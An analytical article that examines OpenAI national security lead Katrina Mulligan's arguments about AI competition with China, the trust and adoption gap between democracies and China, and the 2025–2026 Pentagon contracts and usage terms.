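# Katrina Mulligan on AI, competition with China and the advantage of democracies

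## Mulligan's role and her case for American leadership

Katrina Mulligan heads national security partnerships at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. She joined the company after holding senior posts in the US government. Since 2025 she has argued in talks and interviews that the United States and other democracies could build the most advanced artificial intelligence and still lose to China, because their publics and governments are slower to trust and use it. Her argument is part of a long-running debate in Washington over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and how far American companies can stay ahead of Chinese ones in building it.

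### From government to OpenAI

Mulligan spent much of her career before OpenAI working on intelligence and defense. According to the Blavatnik School of Government (2025), she served on the National Security Council staff in 2013 and 2014 as director for disclosures response, managing the government's reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks of intelligence documents. She also worked in the Justice Department and the intelligence community. Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, a short biography from 2024, also lists her as acting vice president for national security at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. At the Pentagon she was principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict, and then chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, secretary of the Army under President Biden.

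Mulligan joined OpenAI in February 2024, as The Intercept's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP* reports, and was its first hire with a national security brief. In UCLA Law's March 2026 interview, *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security*, she explains that she made the move because she knew how hard it is to get a government moving without an emergency, and had become convinced that AI companies, not governments, would make "the most important national security decisions of this decade". At OpenAI she designs guardrails, structures agreements with the Pentagon and other security customers, and negotiates their terms. She therefore has a commercial interest in her conclusion, since a government that adopts AI faster is a better customer for OpenAI.

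Mulligan's title has varied. The 2024 biography and the UCLA interview both describe her role as national security "policy and partnerships", while the Oxford school mentions only partnerships. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, who appears in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Baker's job sounds similar to Mulligan's, but Baker's statements are not evidence of Mulligan's views.

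### Three contests with China

Mulligan gave her fullest account of the competition with China on a panel in July 2025, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). She appeared with Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. Chhabra divided the competition into three contests. The race to the frontier is about who has the most advanced models. Diffusion is about whose AI the rest of the world uses. Adoption is about how quickly a country puts AI to work in its own government, armed forces and economy. Chhabra said the United States could win the first two and still meet "some sort of strategic surprise" if it adopted AI too slowly.

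Mulligan immediately interrupted to stress the importance of adoption. She cited a survey that found much lower trust in AI in the West than in China, and said Americans might win the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) and then be too scared to use it. In the UCLA interview eight months later, she again called trust "by far" the biggest issue.

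Mulligan discussed the diffusion of AI only when an audience member asked about developing countries. She answered that people there are keen on AI, and that if they build on Chinese and open models, the values in those models will reach everyone who uses what they build. As an example of an American response, she cited 1-800-ChatGPT, which OpenAI set up after finding that many people were interested but lacked Wi-Fi. The service let anyone with a phone line talk to the model, and callers in developing countries used it for health advice, among other things.

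Mulligan had less to say at Aspen about the frontier itself. Chhabra reduced the competition to "chips, talent, and energy" and said that China had added about 400 gigawatts of power capacity the previous year, compared with 56 in the United States.

### China, export controls and speed

Mulligan's most direct remarks on how the United States can stay ahead come from a 2025 conference held by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with security clearances, quotes her as saying, "We'd be wise not to underestimate China." She said that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, "matter", but that the country has to innovate faster and its advantage "has always been creativity, openness, and speed". The reporter selected these quotes and left out the surrounding remarks. The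 same article says she joined OpenAI when ChatGPT was barely six months old, which would be the spring of 2023. That conflicts with other accounts, so the article is not a source to rely on heavily.

Her pairing of controls with faster innovation has some support. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese labs and slow them down. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for close to twenty years, is less favorable. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (mid-2026), he recalls that the day after the sanctions came in, officials called his friends in the Chinese semiconductor industry to offer money and customers. Beijing then made data centers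 buy a share of their chips from domestic suppliers. By 2026, Graylin says, a Chinese food delivery company had trained a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. If both are right, controls give the United States time but also help build China's future chip industry, so how the United States uses that time matters a good deal. Mulligan's remark is compatible with that reasoning, though she does not state it explicitly.

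"Openness" is the least clear of the advantages she names. It fits the American habit of drawing talent from abroad. She said at the same conference that roughly half of the research team at OpenAI, her own company, "aren't U.S. persons" (the legal term "U.S. persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees). She said they share certain democratic values but no single worldview. That advantage depends on visa policy. Graylin argues that American restrictions on Chinese students helped DeepSeek, the lab whose low-cost models startled Silicon Valley in early 2025, recruit top graduates who would once have left China. If openness means publishing models, China has the better claim to it. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, while Alibaba's Qwen is open-weight, meaning anybody can download and run it. By Graylin's count, Qwen has about 200,000 variants.

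Mulligan has also made remarks that fit poorly with the view of AI as a simple contest between nations. At the Blavatnik School in Oxford on October 16, 2025, she said that "no one company should dominate on this technology", according to *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. She also called international cooperation vital because every country has "land, energy, and power" to contribute. The report paraphrases her call for cooperation and doesn't make clear whether she meant cooperation with China or only among friendly states.

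Mulligan has said very little about allies in particular. She speaks of "democracies", "democratic nations" and "the Western world", but she does not say in either the Aspen transcript or the UCLA interview what allied governments should do or what they would get from American leadership. R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official who joined Chan on the Brookings podcast, described European anxiety at the 2026 Munich Security Conference about depending on American AI companies, since Washington could order those companies to cut Europeans off. Mulligan's case for democracies winning together needs to address this concern.

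### A technology without government at the table

Mulligan's sense of urgency rests on a historical claim that she has made at least three times. In the UCLA Law version, she says this is "the first time in American history" that private companies alone have developed a technology of such consequence, "with no direct government involvement". She lists electricity, nuclear fission, the internet, the human genome project and GPS as earlier advances in which the government was a direct stakeholder. At Aspen, she replaced the genome project with CRISPR, the gene-editing method. The claim helps to explain why she thinks officials struggle with AI: they did not see it develop in their own laboratories, and the companies have to tell them about it. She said at Aspen that a presidential transition then caused a delay of six months or more, because the companies had to begin the conversation again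 with "a whole new cast of characters".

Fission, GPS and the internet fit the claim well because the Manhattan Project, the Defense Department and the Pentagon's research agency created or paid for them. Electricity does not fit, because private companies built the early systems. Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882 with private money, and George Westinghouse's private company spread the alternating current that displaced Edison's system. Insurers and engineers wrote the first National Electrical Code in 1897. Wisconsin and New York put electric utilities under state commissions in 1907, and the federal government became a major builder and lender only in the 1930s, with the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Rural Electrification Administration. For its first decades, American electricity was largely a private business with local permits, and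 in that respect it was closer to AI today than to the atomic bomb.

Mulligan's phrase "first time in American history" is too strong, as her favorite comparison, electricity, shows. At Aspen she said that the makers of electricity "had government partnership" in learning to make it safe, which is true of the later period, when the wires were already in people's homes. Washington does have less inside knowledge of frontier AI than it once had of fission or GPS. But electricity also suggests that a government can get involved late and still do a great deal.

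The description "no direct government involvement" also soon became outdated. Mulligan told the Aspen audience that OpenAI had put its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, on a classified government supercomputer, and that the Pentagon had just signed contracts with several frontier labs. That made the government a customer, not a co-developer. By Graylin's account, the government went further in mid-2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline and OpenAI had to limit access to its next model. The government may still have no role in designing models, but it now has some control over their release. The Intercept's source at OpenAI remembered worried conversations about outright nationalization, some of them with Mulligan.

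### The size of the American lead

Most late-2026 estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, measured by how long Chinese labs take to match what an American lab has already released. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In the spring, the US government's testing center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

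In July the American lead suddenly seemed to disappear when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The release prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late September, however, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally estimated the American lead at around six months. In November, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lead in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

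祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the gap between American and Chinese models has widened again. In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reviewed the latest Artificial Analysis ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. No Chinese model is in the top ten. This is partly because the firm rebuilt the test in late October with more real software engineering, research tasks and unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version. 祁 considers the new version fairer because it measures long, difficult work rather than the recall of facts.

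Some figures make the gap look tiny because they measure differences in test scores rather than time, and scores bunch together once every good model can answer most of a test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, and Graylin puts it at 2 or 3 percent. On the rebuilt index, the best Chinese model is 28 percent below the leader.

Even so, Mulligan's warning against underestimating China is still relevant. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The American lead of six to nine months over these competitors is real, but it is short for a defense ministry that takes years to buy things.

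### Whether there is a race

Graylin says the United States and China are not in a race, because they are not heading for the same endpoint. Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington believe that the first AGI will improve itself, quickly become superintelligent and give whoever built it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Graylin doubts this, because even a very intelligent system needs data, tools and experiments to learn anything new, and experiments take time. China, meanwhile, wants good-enough AI in as many workplaces as possible. He says its AI Plus plan aims to reach 70 percent of industry within four or five years and 90 percent within nine or ten.

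Graylin's best evidence that China is not racing to build AGI is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington offered to sell them. He reckons the chips are about twice as good as Huawei's, but Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers. He adds that leads on benchmarks do not last, and that the United States is spending over a trillion dollars a year to hold one while China spends 50 to 80 billion. He would rather have the two countries share warnings about security threats, and have labs pool their efforts in a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

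Much of this objection applies to Chhabra's frontier contest and doesn't affect Mulligan's main point. If China is putting AI into its factories while Americans pursue higher benchmark scores, that is what she fears. The objection does weaken her talk of winning and the case for "innovate faster" as a response to China. James Lindsay, the podcast's host, remarked that nobody can really be said to have won the electricity race, which is awkward for Mulligan because she repeatedly compares AI to electricity.

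The best reply to this objection comes from Chan and Edelman, who accept half of it. Both say that describing the competition as a race is too simple, and Chan describes Chinese aims much as Graylin does. But Edelman says that the United States must stay at the frontier "without question", and he sees the gains as coming from spreading AI through the economy and from a few narrow but important national security uses. In those security uses, being ahead matters whatever the two countries' wider goals are. A military that finds flaws in its rival's software months earlier has an advantage even if the rival never wanted AGI. Edelman also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into politics in China than in the United States, where he sees it partly as a justification after the fact.

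The H200 refusal can be read this way too. By Graylin's own account, Beijing gave up perhaps one to three months of progress in exchange for independence from American suppliers, as a government might if it expected a long rivalry. His claim that leads do not last has held up less well since the summer. Kimi K3 came close to the top in July, but by December its successor ranked twelfth, though on a harder test.

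## The claim that democracies could build the best AI and lose on adoption

A country that trails in building AI could still gain more from it by using it more widely. Mulligan has warned of this since at least June 2025, when she spoke to a reporter at an AI event in Washington. Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025) reports her saying that trust in AI is low across the Western world and in "the high 70s" in China and the rest of the developing world. The reporter paraphrased her as fearing that China would use AI more and pull ahead in productivity, economic growth and quality of life. She also guessed that "we are at most a couple of months ahead" of China, down from a lead of six months to a year. A shorter lead makes adoption more important, though later estimates of the lead are longer.

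A month later, on the Aspen Security Forum panel, the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, was the first to speak of people being too scared to use AGI, and Mulligan repeated the words. By March 2026 she had her own wording, telling UCLA Law that democracies could win on technology and "lose the race on adoption". In August 2026 she took the subject to the podcast *3 Takeaways*. Her argument has four steps:

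1. AI's benefits come from using it throughout existing systems, as electricity's did.
2. People and institutions use a technology widely only if they trust it.
3. About 30 percent of Americans trust AI, while in China the figure is above 70 percent.
4. The United States could therefore lead in the technology and lose the advantage to a country that uses it more.

Mulligan cites data only for the trust figures. For the rest she relies mainly on a comparison with electricity.

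### The comparison with electricity

In the UCLA interview, Mulligan calls AI a "general-purpose technology, like electricity". She says its effects come from building it into health care, logistics, defense and science, often where nobody notices. At Aspen, she told the audience that they were sitting a few feet from an outlet that could kill them, and didn't think about it because society had made electricity "safe enough". She told Defense One that early electricity caused home fires, and that getting the good out of AI "involves getting out of the defensive crouch".

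The electrification of American factories supports her view that the benefits come from use. Factories began buying electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained far more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

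But that delay came from owners having to rebuild their factories and had little to do with fear, and AI may be slow for the same reason. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, an August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a bank whose programmers write code twice as fast with AI while the managers who approve it work at the old pace. Mallaby suggests, for the sake of argument, that an organization like this might gain only 10 percent. Chhabra made a similar point at Aspen, saying that the big change comes when people redesign how they do a job, not when they get a chatbot. Distrust is only one of several obstacles, so a country whose people trusted AI completely could still be slow to benefit.

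### The surveys behind the trust gap

The figures come from the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey that now covers about 34,000 people in 28 countries. Edelman is a public relations firm, as Fortune (2026) notes, and it advises companies on how to win trust, so it has a reason to publicize low trust. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans and 49 percent of people worldwide. Axios' *China's people trust AI more than Americans do* (2025) reported the results earlier and for more countries. India (77 percent), Nigeria (76) and Thailand (73) ranked above China, while Canada (30), the United Kingdom (28) and Ireland (24) ranked below the United States.

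Mulligan therefore has the American and Chinese numbers right, but she exaggerates when she extends the high figure to "the rest of the developing world", as she did at Aspen, or to "much of the rest of the world", as she did in the UCLA interview. China's score was the fourth highest in the survey, and only just above 70.

Edelman asks people, "How much do you trust the below technology?" They answer on a nine-point scale, and the firm counts the top four points as trust. Someone who picks the middle point neither trusts nor distrusts AI, so a score of 32 percent does not mean that the other 68 percent distrust it.

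The gap has since grown. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between October 17 and 27, 2025, for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Trust in AI was 87 percent in China and still 32 percent in the United States, a difference of 55 points. The Chinese figure had gone from 78 percent in November 2023 to 72 and then to 87, and those swings are much larger than the poll's margin of error of about three points. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of the annual survey, Americans' trust in technology companies was around 30 points below that of the Chinese, and the difference was larger for AI companies.

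Surveys by others confirm that Americans are wary. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a May 2026 poll of 1,048 American adults by the research company Morning Consult. In the poll, 37 percent trusted AI a lot or some, and 36 percent did not trust it at all, up from 27 percent the previous August.

Morning Consult also tracks net trust in ChatGPT (the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it) in 28 countries, not including China. The United States scores 18, India 73, Brazil 56 and South Korea 47. All four are democracies, so it is hard to see this as a divide between democracies and authoritarian states. Laughlin blames the rich English-speaking world, but Sweden and the Netherlands score lower than the United States. National wealth fits the scores better, though South Korea is an exception. Patterson suggests that people in rich countries feel they have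 more to lose, while people in poorer ones see a chance to catch up. Mulligan's warning therefore applies to rich Western democracies, which is closer to how she put it at Aspen than to her later wording.

### What stated trust means in China

Chinese respondents say they trust almost everything more than Americans do. In 2025, average trust in business, government, media and nongovernmental organizations was 77 percent in China and 47 percent in the United States (Edelman 2026). That 30-point gap is three-quarters the size of the 40-point gap on AI in the same year's survey, so much of the gap on AI may have nothing to do with AI itself.

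People may also hide their doubts. Jones links China's high scores to its tightly controlled information and limited free press. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, though it asked everyone else. Patterson describes large public events, including fights between AI-powered robots, that the Chinese government puts on to get people excited about AI. The government has also made AI a national goal, so a cautious person might take a question about AI as a question about official policy.

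Still, much of the enthusiasm in the Chinese answers is probably real. India and Nigeria scored higher than China in early 2025, and people there can criticize their governments more freely. Chinese respondents also admit to some worries. Among those who used AI less than once a month, 28 percent told Edelman they were concerned about how AI companies protect their data, though only 5 percent said they did not trust the technology. The true gap in trust is likely smaller than 40 or 55 points, but nobody can say by how much.

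### From trust to use

Within a single country, people who trust AI tend to be more willing to use it. Edelman found that 43 percent of Americans who trust AI embrace its growing use and 14 percent reject it. Among those who distrust AI, 3 percent embrace its growing use and 74 percent reject it. When the firm asked Americans who rarely use AI why, 70 percent mentioned trust, mostly worries about their data or distrust of the technology itself, and 55 percent mentioned a lack of interest, need or opportunity.

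The link is weaker between countries. The same poll asked employees whether they used AI at work at least weekly:

| Country | Trust AI (percent) | Embrace its growing use (percent) | Use it weekly at work (percent of employees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | 54 | 60 |
| Brazil | 67 | 35 | 61 |
| Germany | 39 | 16 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 18 | 37 |
| United States | 32 | 17 | 37 |

China leads the United States by 55 points on trust but by only 23 on weekly use. Brazilians use AI at work as much as the Chinese do, although their trust is 20 points lower. China's lead in use is still large, and other research supports it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a University of Melbourne survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80 percent of employees in China said they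 regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries.

Both surveys used online panels, which in developing countries tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. But Stanford HAI adds that data on whole populations show a different pattern, in which AI use rises with a country's income per person. China could therefore be well ahead in offices but much less so across its whole population. The United States does badly on this kind of measure for a rich country. Patterson and Mallaby report that Microsoft ranks it 24th in the world for AI use, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates near the top. That ranking supports Mulligan's complaint that Americans are slow to use what their companies build, but it doesn't show how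 far ahead China is.

American behavior over time is a harder problem for her argument. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Use kept growing even as the share who did not trust AI at all rose by nine points. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it, perhaps because it is handy or their employer expects it. Low trust may still limit which tasks they hand over. Few people need to trust a chatbot much to let it draft an email, but putting it in charge of their medical care or savings requires more trust. Edelman found that 67 percent of people who trust AI could see themselves soon letting it manage their finances, compared with 11 percent of those who distrust it.

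Using AI may also lead people to trust it. In the four countries that Edelman compared, trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people it had helped to understand complicated ideas than among people who saw no effect. In Japan, Laughlin found that trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rose along with their use. So a government that wants more trust might do well to start with useful applications. That fits a line Mulligan used at both Aspen and Oxford, that you don't get fit by reading about working out. But Americans have been using AI more and trusting it less, so use alone is not enough to build trust.

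There is also little evidence yet on whether using AI widely gives a country an advantage. Patterson says it is much too early to know whether AI is making any country much more productive.

### Whether public trust holds back agencies

Mulligan uses "trust" for two different things. Edelman's figures measure the public's trust. In the UCLA interview she then says that the American government is moving "far slower than our adversaries", and that the remedy begins with trust in AI's "ability to be safely and effectively used for government purposes". That is mostly officials' trust, which no poll of the general public measures. She gives no figures for how fast those adversaries are moving.

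The delays she described at Aspen had little to do with voters. She blamed the presidential transition and said AI was not available at every Pentagon workstation. Asked whether officials took the subject seriously, she replied, "When they understand it, they take it seriously." Commanders can order their forces to use AI regardless of public opinion, and Chhabra said adoption goes fastest when a combatant commander, who runs American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations, starts using it and tells everyone else to do so.

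The timing doesn't suggest that public trust matters much here either. Americans' trust in AI rose by just two points in Edelman's polling between November 2023 and October 2025. During the same period, according to Chhabra, the Pentagon moved from pilot projects to real contracts with AI companies.

Public opinion can still affect the agencies through Congress. Defense One warns that hostility to AI could undermine funding for research, and a scandal could lead lawmakers to stop a program. Americans are especially doubtful about the government's use of AI. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, the federal government came last of 16 choices, below Hollywood and social media platforms. Someone can be happy with a chatbot and still object to the Internal Revenue Service using one. If government use is what worries people, more enthusiasm for AI in general will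 not help an agency much.

### Better safeguards or more persuasion

Much of this distrust may be a sensible response to real risks. Americans in Laughlin's poll most often complained that people use AI products to spread misinformation and that the products threaten jobs. A third said that AI companies collect and misuse personal data, and only 12 percent thought the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. Half wanted the country to adopt AI slowly or avoid it. Defense One adds that presenting a choice between embracing AI and falling under autocratic influence does not persuade citizens who see their own leaders "behaving autocratically".

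If the distrust is reasonable, the remedy is to make AI safer and its makers more accountable, and even Edelman's own polling supports this. The firm asked Americans which of 13 changes might make them more enthusiastic about AI. Evidence that AI was helping the country came first at 64 percent, 59 percent chose more openness about AI's errors, and hearing fewer media stories about AI nightmares came last at 38 percent. In *The AI Trust Imperative*, Westcott, Edelman's technology chair, calls for "thoughtful design, strong oversight, and proactive engagement". Americans also worry more about too little regulation than too much. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41 percent thought federal rules would not go far enough, and 27 percent thought they would go too far.

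Mulligan accepts a good part of this. At Aspen she said that AI "will undoubtedly enable some things that we don't want" and that all of society had to deal with them. She proposed that military use of AI start with health care rather than the battlefield, where it needs more testing. At the conference that ClearanceJobs covered, she said of the industry that "we don't have all the answers". At other times she treats distrust as a lack of up-to-date information. In Oxford, according to Cherwell, she listed the beliefs that AI is a "black box" or "too risky" among outdated misconceptions. Yet when somebody there asked what concerned her most, she named mass surveillance, removing humans from decisions and weapons development, all serious risks that many skeptics would also list.

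Three months earlier, at Aspen, she had given a different answer. She told the audience that people often ask her for the biggest risk from AI, and she always says that it is "keeping on doing things the same way". She had just been talking about office work at the Pentagon and whether AI could help it pass an audit. She has a point in that setting, since delay can do harm that is easy to miss in a safety review. Her answer is much less convincing as a ranking of all the risks of AI, because an agency can modernize its accounts quickly and still be slow to let a model choose targets or search through citizens' data.

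Her comparison with electricity is also a better argument for safeguards than for persuasion. People stopped fearing electrical outlets largely because engineers, insurers and inspectors made the wiring safer. OpenAI took a step in that direction in August 2026 with *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to follow how governments use AI. Adopting AI quickly without such checks could widen the trust gap. Patterson says that a company can lose its customers' trust altogether if its public-facing AI goes wrong, and a government agency that Americans already distrust has less trust to begin with.

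## What she wants government to do, and within what limits

Mulligan wants the United States to compete with China by changing how its agencies work. She wants them to give every employee AI tools, redesign a few central processes around AI, and use custom models trained on government data. She also wants officials to be able to examine new models before companies release them. OpenAI would earn money from most of these changes.

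### From chatbots to redesigned work

Mulligan starts with access because she expects users to find the best applications. She told a defense technology conference in June 2025 that OpenAI would have good ideas, but that the most brilliant ones would come from "the men and women who serve". According to Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025), she suggested beginning with "toil", such as the grueling parts of a junior cybersecurity analyst's job.

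Access has since grown quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, serves 3 million civilian and military staff, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that a military version of ChatGPT went live there on August 31, 2026, for work with sensitive but unclassified information. A few weeks later, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that roughly two-thirds of the staff had used the platform in a week. That is a big change from the patchy access Mulligan had complained about at Aspen 14 months earlier. But the count covers every company's models on the platform and doesn't measure how much work people did with them.

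Mulligan doesn't expect chatbots alone to change much. ClearanceJobs reports that at the Cipher Brief conference she advised agencies to find "the three to five processes that define your mission" and reinvent them with AI. AI Accelerator Institute, which hosted another of her talks, summarizes her as saying that the people who run a mission should control this work, not the IT department alone. Reinventing a process is much harder than handing out accounts, and no figure comparable to GenAI.mil's measures agencies' progress.

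At Aspen she also called for models trained on government data to do things with "no commercial application", which she said would give the government "an asymmetric advantage". She wanted officials to be able to "see under the hood" before a model was released. Companies already gave some previews, she said, but only when people like her and Chhabra arranged them. By mid-2026 the US government had gone further and was restricting some models itself.

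### The laboratories and the 2025 contracts

Mulligan's favorite example of a government moving fast is OpenAI's work with the US national laboratories, its first federal partner. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, announced in January 2025 that it would use OpenAI's models for national security research, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI then put its model weights on a classified government supercomputer. Mulligan told the Aspen Security Forum that this was the first time the weights had left the company's own infrastructure. She said it took only months to go from a signed contract to a running model.

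The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories use calculation and smaller experiments to certify every year that the stockpile works. Mulligan said that this gets harder each year and that AI could help the country do without tests for longer. She was replying to Emma Belcher, president of the arms control foundation Ploughshares, who had asked about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. Mulligan said she didn't know the studies, and that a war game OpenAI had just hosted at Aspen had ended differently. One game is weak evidence against several studies. The laboratories are also an unusually easy place to start, because they have supercomputers and plenty of scientists who can check a model's work, while most agencies have neither.

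She also praised the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies. It announced OpenAI's contract, worth up to $200 million, in June and had similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI by July. Mulligan said the Pentagon normally decides in secret what it needs and asks industry to supply it. This time, she said, it admitted that it didn't know and asked the companies to help it find out. She said the companies had "a better insight into what it should be doing" than the Pentagon did. Chhabra, whose company held one of the contracts, agreed that this was the right approach.

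The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained by suing the Pentagon. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) Under the contracts, the Pentagon could brief AI companies on its missions and plans for AI, and the companies would comment on its AI strategy, run simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The same objection applies to Mulligan's view of who knows best what the Pentagon needs. When the Pentagon doesn't know what it wants, it can learn a lot from the companies, but it needs independent advice on when to buy less.

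### The Army's 125 million hours

According to the AI Accelerator Institute summary, Mulligan says AI could automate 500 hours of manual work on each of 250,000 Army contracts a year. That is 125 million hours, or the work of 62,500 people at 2,000 hours each. The summary is promotional and gives no source for the hours per contract or the number of contracts.

The total is far more hours than the Army's contracting workforce could work. The Army Contracting Command, which does most of the Army's buying, has had roughly 6,000 soldiers and civilians in recent years. They work about 12 million hours a year, or 48 hours for each of the 250,000 contracts, so AI can't save them 500 hours per contract. Even the whole Pentagon has only about 30,000 contracting specialists.

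The hours might include work by others, such as the offices that write requirements, lawyers, finance staff and the companies that bid. More likely, 500 hours is typical of a big contract, while the 250,000 includes many small orders that take a day or two. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that every contract takes at least 500 hours of work that AI can do and nobody spends time checking the results. Mulligan's general point holds even with much smaller numbers. If AI saved the command a fifth of its time, the Army would gain about 2.4 million hours a year, or 1,200 full-time staff.

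### Where she would start

When the Aspen moderator asked about the battlefield, Mulligan said, "I would advise that we not start there." She instead favored military health care, including work on traumatic brain injury. She also favored "the boring back office things", which she expected to free up money and people for the rest of the Pentagon. She later showed similar caution in Oxford, where she named mass surveillance, weapons development and removing humans from decisions as concerns.

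The limits Mulligan sets are mostly about what to do first. At Aspen she said that surveillance and removing humans from critical decisions were things "we aren't in the business of doing right now", and that OpenAI would need to "stress test" its policies as models improved. The Pentagon was less cautious about what to do first. Its notice of OpenAI's contract, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025), had already listed "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Mulligan herself described showing officials what AI could do for drone development and satellite imagery analysis.

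She also wanted AI to help intelligence officers pull together "disparate threads of information" from more data than people can read. That is a reasonable use against a foreign military, but the same ability makes mass surveillance of Americans practical, and it was at the center of the dispute that followed.

### The February 2026 agreement

Mulligan's remedy for slow adoption in government begins with trust, and in February 2026 OpenAI asked the public for a great deal of it.

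The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their models. OpenAI agreed to those terms for GenAI.mil in early February, after months of deliberation over whether its employees would accept it, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI kept ChatGPT's usual guardrails. Anthropic would not accept such terms for classified networks without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Pentagon collapsed on February 27. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, citing The New York Times, says the last sticking point was bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their location and web browsing. The Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement.

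OpenAI set out its case the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the Pentagon could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argued that these limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's earlier ones because they didn't depend on the contract alone. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, with safety systems under its own control and software to detect misuse. It would not install the models on drones or other devices, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved, and OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. The company also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

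The published clauses were weaker than the summary. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes". Its ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applied where law or policy "requires human control", and its surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI answered that the contract locked in the laws and policies of the day, so later changes could not loosen it. The weapons clause cites a directive by its date, but the surveillance clause only names the relevant laws. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing.

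### Mulligan's posts on purchased data

On X, Mulligan defended the agreement. When a user asked whether it would let the Pentagon get or analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this."

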